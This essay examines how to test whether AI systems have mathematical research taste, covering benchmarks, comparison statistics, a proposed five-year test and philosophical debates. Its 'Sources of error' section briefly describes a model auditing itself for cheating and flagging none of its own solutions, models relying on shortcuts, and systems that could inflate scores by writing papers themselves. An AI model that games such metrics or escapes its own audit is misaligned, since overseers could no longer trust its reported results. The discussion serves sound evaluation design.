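Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every model released from January 2026 onwards. They still mostly found Snyder's questions more valuable than the models'. So models can become much better at designing studies without improving as much at choosing what to study.

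The second result is less certain than the first, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If their choices had been random, the models would have won about half of the comparisons. The models won less often, so either the human graders shared a slight preference for Snyder's questions or the AI graders account for much of the gap. The comparison was also hard for the models, since it set their ordinary output against a leading scholar's highly cited work.

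A mathematical version could separate the question of how promising a plan of attack is from the question of how much an answer would teach us. Its designers should first check that mathematicians agree on the second question more than these graders did, because no model can do well on it if they don't.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Blind comparisons are cheap, but a small number of them can't show much. In Kambhamettu and colleagues' study, a mathematician preferred the graph-building agent's conjecture in 8 of 12 pairs. Coin tosses would give 8 or more with probability

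(495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 0.194,

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 wins. Four wins or fewer would be equally surprising in the other direction, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.39.

With 12 pairs, a result is significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if one agent wins at least 10. If mathematicians preferred one agent's conjectures 67 per cent of the time, that agent would win 10 or more pairs only about 19 per cent of the time, so the experiment would usually miss a substantial preference.

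For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true preference p, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))/(p − 0.5))².

For p = 0.67 this gives 66 pairs. A more exact calculation gives about 70, of which one side must win at least 44. Weaker preferences need more pairs, about 194 for 60 per cent and about 780 for 55 per cent.

Adding pairs helps more than asking more judges about the same pairs. If m judges each give a verdict on a pair and any two verdicts have correlation r, the m verdicts are equivalent to m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With three judges and r = 0.5, that is 1.5. At that correlation, the 90 verdicts that three language models gave on 30 pairs of conjectures would be equivalent to 45 independent verdicts.

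### Forecasts of later use

Researchers can test a model's taste by scoring its predictions of what will happen, rather than by asking judges what they prefer. Suppose a model gives a 0.8 probability that other mathematicians will use a result within five years. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 0.04 if they use it and 0.64 if they don't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25.

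Citations are the easiest outcome to count, but Gangloff could predict them only a little better than chance. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that citations are "a very bad proxy" for mathematical productivity. Many papers cite work on the Riemann hypothesis, for instance, without making any progress towards it.

Litt suggested waiting five years and counting how many new results people have proved with an idea. The polynomial method, which came from a proof about finite fields, would do very well on this measure, while a long calculation that settles one contest problem would score nothing. This measure tracks fruitfulness much more closely than citations do, but someone has to read the later papers to check whether they use the idea.

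### Fixing the problem or fixing the solver

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It assigns the problems and measures only the other two abilities. Each of its eight machine-learning tasks has a numerical score to improve. The model being tested designs the experiments, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports the results. Each run gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI systems.

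The main measure compares how much computing a human expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier against the best human attempt on each task was 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task.

This is strong evidence that models can plan research efficiently once someone has chosen the problem and the scoring rule. There is less evidence about original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. None contained a structural component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human solutions. In four tasks, they also hid the scoring rule, which is closer to the situation of a mathematician choosing a problem, who has no such rule. Claude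 Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

TasteVal's separation of choosing problems from solving them could still be useful in mathematics. To test problem selection, researchers could have different choosers pick from the same pool, then give every chosen problem to the same AI system with the same budget.

A company's overall success rate can't replace this comparison. Leech and colleagues contrast OpenAI's success rate in October, about 9 per cent, with 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. The October problems may have been harder, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the solver had become worse. If one solver settled 9 per cent of problems drawn at random from a pool and 20 per cent of those a model picked from the same pool, that would show the model can pick problems the solver is more likely to settle. To show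 taste, the solved problems would also have to be worth solving, because a model could raise the success rate by picking easy exercises.

A test of problem choice should report both time and money, because budgets can be equal in one but not the other. In TasteVal, people and models had the same computing time, but an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, including salary, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5.

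### What First Proof's referees grade

Human referees could judge the mathematics that comes from the chosen problems, and First Proof has shown that such refereeing is practical. For its second batch, about 30 specialists graded 39 AI solutions to ten problems. Each solution carried a random animal name, so the referees didn't know which system had written it. At least two referees read each solution, and the editors turned their reports into one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject.

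Referees gave the most weight to correctness. They also commented on novelty, exposition and citations, but the editors told them to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written. A routine proof and an inspired one could therefore receive the same verdict, and only the written reports would show the difference. For a problem about random heat flow, for example, the reports showed that one system's new approach had impressed the referees.

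Abouzaid and colleagues also had each problem's author state in advance how hard the problem was and what was new in their own proof. Richard Schwartz, whose problem was a variant of one he had already solved, wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own. Because he wrote this down first, nobody could change the standard afterwards. Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting his earlier proof.

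Scores have since improved. First Proof (2026) reported in October that one system answered nine of the third batch's ten problems correctly, and that each problem was solved by at least one system. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) scores correctness, exposition and attribution separately. But mathematicians still supply every question, so the grading does not assess whether the questions were worth asking. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding new conjectures and the right definitions at least as important as proving things.

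### The Birch test

The Birch test applies to conjectures. Yang-Hui He (2024) recalls in *A Triumvirate of AI Driven Theoretical Discovery* that the organisers of a Cambridge workshop wanted criteria for AI-assisted conjectures and were inspired by a talk by Bryan Birch. *Mathematics* (2025) lists the three conditions: no person may choose the data, the literature or the algorithm; the statement must mean something to a human expert; and it must matter to the scientific community.

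Requiring a meaningful statement excludes accurate predictions that nobody can turn into mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) describes how Yang-Hui He trained neural networks in 2017 to guess properties of certain geometric spaces. Their guesses were soon right more than 90 per cent of the time but did not amount to a conjecture.

According to *Mathematics*, no discovery had met all three conditions by November 2025. Murmurations, which are wave-like patterns in data about elliptic curves, were among the closest. It can be hard to tell whether a discovery is automatic, as with Das's HypothesiX, because someone always starts the program and gives it a topic.

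The test also covers one discovery at a time and does not count failures. A program that wrote a million conjectures could pass because a mathematician found a single good one among them, but the mathematician would have shown the taste. A test of the program's taste would have to limit how many conjectures the program could submit.

### Sources of error

A judge who recognises a famous problem may repeat its reputation instead of assessing its merit. Hall and Myers reduced this risk by choosing human graders who knew little of Snyder's work, but it is much harder to find a language model that wasn't trained on text about a well-known problem. Testing models on new problems reduces the risk. It also helps to compare a model with a simple rule, such as always picking the problem with the most cited source. If the model does no better than the rule, its choices may reflect only fame.

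Hindsight can also bias tests that use past successes. If a model's proposal is compared with a condensed version of a published paper, the proposal describes a study that nobody has tried, while the paper describes one that worked, and its author may have sharpened the question after seeing the results. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most tests of research judgment are retrospective, because they either rank finished papers or compare generated ideas with later successes. In mathematics, the wording of an old problem may reveal what happened, for instance by using a term that somebody invented to solve it.

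Another danger is using a judge related to the model it judges. In TasteVal, an auditor built on Opus 5.5 checked every model for cheating, including Opus 5.5, and flagged none of that model's final solutions. People confirmed the cases it flagged, which would catch false alarms but not cheating it missed. In TASTE, Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and helped filter them, then scored only 45 per cent on the benchmark. The filtering may have removed the differences that Opus 4.6 could detect.

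A judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. Kambhamettu and colleagues told their AI referees that the burden of proof was on the conjecture, and that an unresolved doubt could never count in its favour. This is a sensible defence against flattery, but it could penalise an unusual conjecture, which is harder to assess than a familiar one.

Publishing a forecast can make it come true. If a company announces that its model rates a problem as important, people will work on it, and their papers will seem to confirm the forecast. This effect could be large in mathematics. Litt says that only about ten people may understand the words in a typical problem, so the record of work on that problem could change greatly if two of them changed what they work on.

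Finally, developers may use the score to train their models. Baig and colleagues found that models given examples of past preferences often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Counts of later papers are also easy to inflate. Over two months, Litt found 12 or 13 new papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. He judged all but one to be nonsense, probably written with language models. A system rewarded for papers about its conjectures could write such papers itself.

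### A five-year test

A test designed to avoid most of these errors could work as follows, using one field such as combinatorics.

1. The organisers collect 1,000 open problems and write them in a common format. Twenty mathematicians and 20 AI systems each choose ten problems, at least three of which they must pose themselves.
2. Everyone has the same two days, the same access to the literature and the same computing budget. For each problem, they forecast whether the solver will settle it and whether outsiders will use the result within five years.
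3. An outside archive stores a dated copy of the choices and forecasts. The organisers add 200 problems drawn at random from the pool and 200 with the most cited sources, then publish all 800 in random order without saying who chose them.
4. Specialists who took no part in the choosing compare at least 70 pairs, each with one problem from a mathematician and one from a model. They say which answer would teach us more and, separately, which problem looks more tractable. Three specialists judge each pair, and some pairs come back later in reverse order as a check on consistency.
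5. One AI system, from a developer with no model among the choosers, then attempts every problem with the same budget. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate $100 to $1,000 of computing per result in OpenAI's October release. At $500 per attempt, 800 attempts would cost $400,000.

The organisers would measure the outcomes three times, and open the list of who chose what only after the last measurement.

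| After | What the organisers measure |
|---|---|
| One year | Problems solved, refuted, or found to be already known or trivial; referees' views of what each answer taught |
| Three years | Papers by outsiders that use a result, method or definition in a proof, rather than just citing it |
| Five years | New theorems that depend on the work; appearances in surveys and courses; a second blind comparison by new judges |

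The comparison with random problems would show whether anyone's choices beat chance. The organisers publish every problem in the same way, so a company can't use an announcement to favour its own model's choices. The forecasts would also show whether the choosers knew which of their problems were promising.

The test would still be weak in several ways. Measuring outcomes takes larger samples than measuring opinions. If outsiders take up 10 per cent of random problems and 20 per cent of a group's choices, the organisers would need about 200 problems per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each group therefore has 20 choosers, but 20 AI systems may not choose independently. Litt noticed that the models he knew tended to solve the same problems, and thought they were much less varied than mathematicians.

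Counting successes also treats them as equal. A mathematician who fails on nine problems but founds a new subject with the tenth may have the best taste in the group, yet would score below someone with three minor successes. The judges could give the important result more weight, but then they would again disagree about importance.

The common solver also biases the test toward problems that suit current AI. A problem like Gowers's R(k), which seemed to need a new method, would probably count as a failure after one year. Mathematicians might also keep their best problems to themselves, for the reason Tao gives.

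The models would be out of date long before the results came in. In TasteVal, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. After five years, the results might be useful mainly for showing which early measures had predicted the later ones, so that researchers could use those early measures on newer models.

Five years may also be too short for definitions, since the full value of Legendre's symbol took more than a century to emerge.

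## Arguments over whether a machine can acquire mathematical taste

A five-year test would show how well particular systems choose problems, but not whether machines face a permanent obstacle. Mathematicians were arguing about that in 2022, well before AI could prove anything important. A symposium that year at the Fields Institute in Toronto discussed an essay in which Akshay Venkatesh imagined "Alephzero", a program that teaches itself university mathematics and then joins the profession. Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), a blog post about the symposium, drew comments from several mathematicians and computer scientists. Later arguments have addressed both whether a machine could learn to choose problems well and whether people should let it choose them.

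### Choosing lemmas and choosing goals

One common suggestion is that computers will prove statements while people, who have the aesthetic sense, tell them what to prove. Gowers opposed this division of labour in his talk at the symposium, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?* We can set out his argument like this:

1. To prove a hard theorem, a program has to choose which intermediate statements to pursue.
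2. Most of the available statements are useless, so a program that can't tell interesting statements from boring ones will prove very little.
3. Therefore a program that proves hard theorems must already be fairly good at recognising what is worth proving.

He also argued that a statement's interest is related to objective features of how it fits into existing mathematics, so computers could learn to recognise interesting statements.

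Some arithmetic supports the first two steps of the argument. With 10 possible moves at each step, finding a 20-step proof can take 10^20 tries, but a program that guesses the right halfway lemma needs only two 10-step searches, or 2 × 10^10 tries. Even if it has to try 1,000 candidate lemmas, it does one five-millionth of the work. With 5 billion candidates the advantage disappears, so the program needs some way to narrow them down.

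The number theorist Will Sawin made a similar point in a comment on Woit's post. He described mathematics as self-similar, because understanding one sentence in a paper can take the same cycle of conjecture, attempted proof and reformulation as a decades-long research programme. If so, an AI system that has learned to work through this cycle for single sentences has had some practice at what longer research requires.

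The best reply is that choosing a lemma and choosing a goal get different feedback. A prover can judge a lemma by whether it helps to reach the goal, but the value of the goal must be judged some other way. An awkward estimate may be essential to one proof and have no use afterwards. Sometimes a lemma does prove useful more widely, as with Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which began as a step in a proof and became an important tool in its own right. But nothing in a prover's reward makes it look for such lemmas.

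The AI proofs of 2026 give the reply some support. In September, after several of them had appeared, Litt (2026) wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems were still arguably worse than people at building theories and asking questions. If skill at proving were as closely linked to skill at choosing goals as Gowers expected, the gap should have been smaller. Gowers might answer that the systems used very fast search in place of some of the taste a human prover needs, or that companies had mostly trained and tested them on other people's questions. Both answers are plausible, but they weaken the argument because they allow a program to become an excellent prover without becoming equally good at choosing goals.

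### A standard that moves

In *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, Venkatesh argues that mathematicians value a concept partly because it saves effort and makes a big argument small enough to hold in mind. Machines can save the same effort, so he concludes that mathematicians will value different concepts as machines spread. For example, an appendix to one of his own papers develops an elaborate theory to decide whether a single number is positive or negative. He likes the theory, but would not have developed it if a machine could have found the answer.

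His historical example is Heinrich Weber's work on modular functions. Modern authors base the subject on a single function, j, while Weber often used another, f, and two close relatives of it. At √−11, the value of f is a solution of

x³ − 2x² + 2x − 2 = 0,

while the value of j is a solution of

x³ − 1,122,662,608x² + 270,413,882,112x − 653,249,011,576,832 = 0.

Weber had a good reason to prefer f, because it saved him labour when he calculated by hand. Computers have removed that reason. But in 1952 Kurt Heegner, a high school teacher, used the relations between Weber's functions to solve a problem of Gauss about which number systems of a certain kind have unique factorisation. Weber's preference therefore had value beyond the labour it saved him.

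If mathematicians' standards change, a model that learns from their past choices will learn outdated standards. In the Philadelphia discussion that Quanta Magazine recorded, Venkatesh said he saw no reason why a machine couldn't produce something he found interesting. But he thought it made little sense to ask whether machines can do what mathematicians value now, because using machines will change what mathematicians value.

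This shows that nobody can train a model on taste once and for all, but it doesn't show that a model can't have taste. Students have always had to learn changing standards, and a model that keeps reading new work could do the same. Parts of the standard may also stay the same. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) points out that mathematics has always been about finding abstractions that help people think efficiently, communicate precisely and solve hard problems. In his original essay, Venkatesh tied the value of a conjecture to its links with other important questions, not just to the effort it saves, and those links remain when proofs become easy to produce.

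Some people want to deliberately change what counts as good mathematics. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* recommends that mathematicians shift their efforts towards the kinds of creativity that AI lacks, such as reorganising a subject or filling gaps between fields. Litt thinks it unwise to keep adjusting to the limits of what models can do, because universities change much more slowly than models improve. Another problem is that if mathematicians redefine good mathematics as whatever machines can't yet do, machines will lack taste by definition, so no experiment could test whether they have it.

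### A game with no final score

The usual example of a machine that acquired judgment comes from chess. Strong players recognise the few moves that deserve calculation instead of examining every one, a skill they call positional understanding. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned a version of this skill by playing against itself. It estimated the result from each position on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and training moved the estimates towards the actual results.

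The argument against a mathematical AlphaZero is that AlphaZero learned its judgment from the final results of games, and mathematics has no equivalent result that settles whether a definition is good. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, thinks mathematicians once had a rough measure of what mattered, since a lemma was important if it helped reach an established goal or break through a famous barrier. Now that machines can break through such barriers, he says, people have to decide what matters without a "hard" technical signal.

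Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, distinguishes two models of mathematical progress. In what she calls the checklist model, mathematics progresses by proving items on a list of major problems. A machine can train on such a list, but someone else has already used their taste to write it. In her "generative encounter" model, progress is open-ended and people keep renegotiating what it is for, so there is no fixed score to train on.

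*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) describes the "centaur" chess tournaments, played between teams of one person and one computer. Before long, teams tended to lose when the person overruled the computer's first choice, and everyone could see this from the results of the games. When a mathematician overrules a model's choice of problem, no comparable result shows who was right, so people could go on overruling good advice, or following bad advice, for a long time.

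Defenders of machine taste can reply that later use provides a score. A definition does well if other people adopt it, and a lemma does well if it shortens later proofs. These results are slow and scarce, because mathematics has only one history, whereas AlphaZero could play millions of games. A program could address this by working through many short artificial histories. In each one, it would choose some definitions in a small theory, let a prover work with them for a day, and measure how much they shortened the proofs of unseen problems. Someone would still have to choose the problems, as with the random equations that Barkeshli and colleagues propose. The signal would be weak and would depend on that human choice, but this is a less serious problem than having no signal.

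Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee sound judgment. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) cites experiments in which weak programs beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting a persistent blind spot for groups of stones arranged in a loop. A loss reveals the blind spot in Go, but one in a machine's mathematical taste could last much longer, because nobody notices a conjecture that the machine failed to make.

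*What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* draws a more hopeful lesson from chess. AlphaZero revived a type of sacrifice that human players had dismissed as unsound, and top players studied its games and revised their own judgment. So people can learn from a machine's taste even when it is new. But the players had seen AlphaZero win. Mathematicians would need a different reason to accept an equally strange definition recommended by a model, probably that the model had used it to prove things they already wanted to know.

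### What papers leave out

Another obstacle is that published proofs leave out the dead ends, which Gowers thought might make models slow to develop a "nose" for good directions. *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a December post on the Computational Complexity blog, contrasts research papers with contest problems, whose solution methods are widely explained online. The blogger has spent weeks on a theorem and written up only the last day's work.

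The post describes a hypothetical in which every mathematician wears a camera that records each conversation and each failed idea. Even this probably wouldn't be enough, because most breakthroughs happen in people's heads, and mathematicians can rarely explain how they had them. Even less is recorded about how mathematicians choose their goals. Papers occasionally mention an approach that failed, but they almost never list the problems their authors considered and dropped.

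One reply comes from the post itself, which suggests that machines may have to learn as graduate students do, from repeated failure. A machine can store every failed attempt, but that would help mainly with proofs, since a log of failed attempts shows little about whether the problem was worth working on.

Eric Lehman, in another comment on Woit's post, argued that a model under enough pressure to imitate mathematical writing has to reproduce some of the thinking behind it. He also suggested that if the best guide to which ideas will be useful is knowing which were useful before, a model could have better taste than any person because it has read far more. He thought it would be funny if machines became better at judging what to prove while people remained better at proving it. So far the opposite has happened, but his argument about breadth of reading could still be right.

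People could also supply part of the missing record. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* suggests that students define the objects in a book for themselves and choose an approach before comparing their choices with the author's. They could also ask a language model to develop an idea in three ways, then rank the results themselves and explain why the model's usual output is mediocre. A model could learn from their explanations if they wrote them down, though it would learn their prejudices along with their insight.

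DeDeo (2023) argues in *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* that to judge that Theorem A matters to Theorem B, someone has to try to prove B, get stuck, and find that A is the way out. DeDeo, who is not a mathematician, can call the Langlands programme important only on other people's authority, much as someone might praise the prose of a book they have never read. In his view, machines follow a mechanical process and do not get stuck, so their reports of what matters are not based on this experience. A program could compute how central A is in the network of proofs, but DeDeo considers this only a proxy. He pictures a "zombie mathematics" in which people celebrate a theorem for its high centrality score.

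We can test how much theorem A helps an automated prover with theorem B by removing A from the prover's library and seeing how much harder B becomes to prove. If B takes 1,000 attempts with A and a million without it, then A helped that prover a lot. DeDeo says that we can't switch off a theorem as a scientist switches off a variable, because nobody knows how mathematics would work if there were only finitely many primes. Withholding a theorem from a prover avoids this problem, since the theorem remains true. DeDeo could fairly answer that the prover still hasn't experienced anything. That matters if taste is a kind of experience, but much less if it is the ability to choose problems that turn out to be worth the effort.

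### Does taste track more than fashion?

Peter Shor, who discovered a fast method for factoring numbers on a quantum computer, finds it remarkable how often an established theorem in one field turns out to be exactly the tool that another field needs. This would be a strange coincidence if mathematicians chose their subjects by fashion alone. His "gut feeling" is that it happens because the people in the first field had good taste. In a comment under Woit's post, he asked whether it would keep happening if computers had free range to choose new directions, and other commenters took up the question.

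Mathematicians with different aims also seem to arrive at the same ideas. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2024), a guest recalls noticing that colleagues who variously valued beauty, technique and applications tended to converge on the same mathematics. Venkatesh gives the example of mathematicians and physicists who independently discovered that certain groups of continuous symmetries come in pairs. Nobody knew until later that the two discoveries were related.

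These examples may be misleading, because people remember the theorems that found a use elsewhere and forget those that didn't. To show that taste was responsible, someone would have to compare how often admired and unadmired theorems found such uses. Venkatesh also asks whether the coincidences reflect the unity of the world, the connectedness of mathematical culture or the limits of our own minds. Two subjects might fit together because people with similar brains and training built both.

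The first commenter under Woit's post took the last view, calling taste "a euphemism for complexity management". People need abstractions because they can hold only a little in mind at once. Machines have different limits, so good taste could be different for them.

Venkatesh illustrates the difference with a contest problem that AlphaProof solved. The problem is to find all positive whole numbers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. For example, if a = 2 and b = 3, the greatest common divisor is 35 when n = 5 but 1 when n = 6. Venkatesh looked at remainders on division by one prime at a time. Number theorists do this by habit, because most of school algebra, including division, still works with such remainders. After several steps, this led him to the number ab + 1.

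AlphaProof worked directly with remainders on division by ab + 1, which usually isn't prime. This makes the algebra less familiar, but the proof is short. For infinitely many n, ab + 1 divides both aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a, so if their greatest common divisor is eventually constant, ab + 1 must divide that constant. For infinitely many other n, aⁿ and bⁿ both leave remainder 1, so ab + 1 must also divide b + 1 and a + 1. But ab + 1 is too large to divide both unless a and b are both 1.

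A trained number theorist can easily translate between these approaches, but machine-made mathematics can be much stranger. A group is a set with an operation and inverses that obey a few simple rules. William McCune used the prover Otter to show that a single rule is enough:

x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u.

This definition has almost as few rules as possible, but Venkatesh says he could never use it in a course, and the machine's proof is about thirty lines of similar formulas.

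Machines have limits too. With 10 possible moves at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further, so even a fast prover needs good abstractions to manage complexity. Current models also learn from human writing and therefore start with human concepts. A machine's taste would therefore probably overlap with ours without matching it. Shor's question suggests a test of whether concepts that systems develop for one subject later solve problems in another. If they did, the systems' taste would reflect more than their own convenience.

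### Who decides what matters

Braverman's main argument does not depend on how good machines become:

1. Every true theorem is equally true, and most have no direct practical use, so their significance comes from the value that people assign to them.
2. Only people can decide what matters to people.
3. Therefore a machine can help mathematicians explore and evaluate, but it cannot decide what matters to them.

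Braverman calls the point "categorical" and applies it even to machines that propose good questions. He is happy to be accused of moving the goalposts, since he thinks moving them is part of the job. He says nobody would blame appraisers for changing their valuations if someone invented alchemy at noon and gold was nearly worthless by dinner. In 2022 a commenter who worked at OpenAI joked under Woit's post that once machines could match Olympiad gold medallists, people would retreat to saying the machines lacked von Neumann's taste. Braverman's argument would hold even if the machines had better taste than von Neumann, so it isn't the retreat the commenter described.

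Kontorovich told the audience in Philadelphia much the same thing, that theorems have no intrinsic value and only mathematicians value them. The logician Edward Huntington made a related point in 1937, in a passage that Venkatesh quotes. Under the rules of an algebra of logic, we must accept that "a and (b or c)" equals "(a and b) or (a and c)". But the rules don't require anyone to ask what the first expression equals, and Huntington traced that question to "human volition".

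Gowers and Shor would probably object that the first premise is only half true. Gold's conductivity, unlike its price, does not depend on what people want. Whether a lemma shortens nine proofs or links two subjects is likewise a matter of fact, although people decide how much they care about it. A machine could be an expert on such facts, and since mathematicians usually care about them, it could often identify what mathematicians would value after a closer look.

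It helps to separate three things that a machine might do with human values:

- It might predict them. For this it needs evidence about people's choices, and Braverman gives no reason to think that prediction is impossible.
- It might share them, by choosing on the same grounds when nobody is grading it. A machine can predict without sharing, just as a critic can guess which film the public will like and prefer another.
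- It might set them, so that a result counts as important because the machine has chosen it. This is what Braverman rules out.

In practice, a model that predicts mathematicians' taste may also end up setting it. Chess players changed their idea of a good move after studying AlphaZero's games, though nobody had given it authority over chess. If mathematicians read whatever a model ranks first, its rankings will gradually shape their taste. The companies that build the models may have their own reasons for favouring some kinds of result. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that commercial interest can redirect the field's priorities and deprive it of its intellectual autonomy. Mathematicians could keep the right to decide what they value, which Braverman's argument establishes, and still lose much of their influence over those values.

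### If machines choose better

Litt assumes that AI will soon be better than people at most or all of mathematics. He imagines a machine that answers the most pressing open questions, explains its results beautifully, knows what people find interesting, and asks fundamental questions of its own. He thinks mathematicians would still be needed, because the machine's answers would not by themselves produce human understanding. His two goals for the profession are to produce and understand high-quality mathematics, and to produce high-quality mathematicians. What counts as high quality is something "we come to" as a community, and it has changed dramatically over time. So on his account, people would still decide what to learn, what to teach and what to call good, even if they no longer led in discovery.

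Etingof and Gerovitch reach a similar position by listing what mathematics is for: discovering truths, contributing to culture, providing tools, and training people to think. They argue that the search for truth is meant to expand human knowledge, and that more theorems alone would not do this, even if AI becomes better than people at choosing questions. They consider the cultural role "irreducibly human", because people need other people to interpret mathematics for them. They also want universities to assess judgment more directly, through talks, discussion and oral examinations, because a list of papers no longer shows that someone has good judgment.

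According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Maryna Viazovska finds the value of mathematics in posing meaningful questions and understanding the answers. Litt, like Etingof and Gerovitch, is preparing for a world in which machines may be better than people at posing such questions, but people still have to understand the answers for themselves.

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, so they can't simply ask for answers and leave the explanations to someone else. If he is right, people who stop understanding mathematics will also get worse at telling machines what they want from it. One reply is that a good adviser can see what a client needs to ask, as a doctor orders tests that a patient has never heard of. But the patient still has to say what hurts and which risks are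 acceptable. Braverman has a similar worry about society as a whole. He thinks people can keep control of a world in which machines do most of the thinking only if many of them, in government and industry as well as universities, can reason mathematically.

None of these arguments depends on human taste being better than a machine's, so a model winning the five-year test would not refute them. But they do imply that a mathematician who insists on choosing for herself may sometimes pick a worse problem than the computer would have, like the human in a centaur team. She can reasonably accept that if she wants to understand a subject, but it is much harder to justify if someone else is waiting for the answer.
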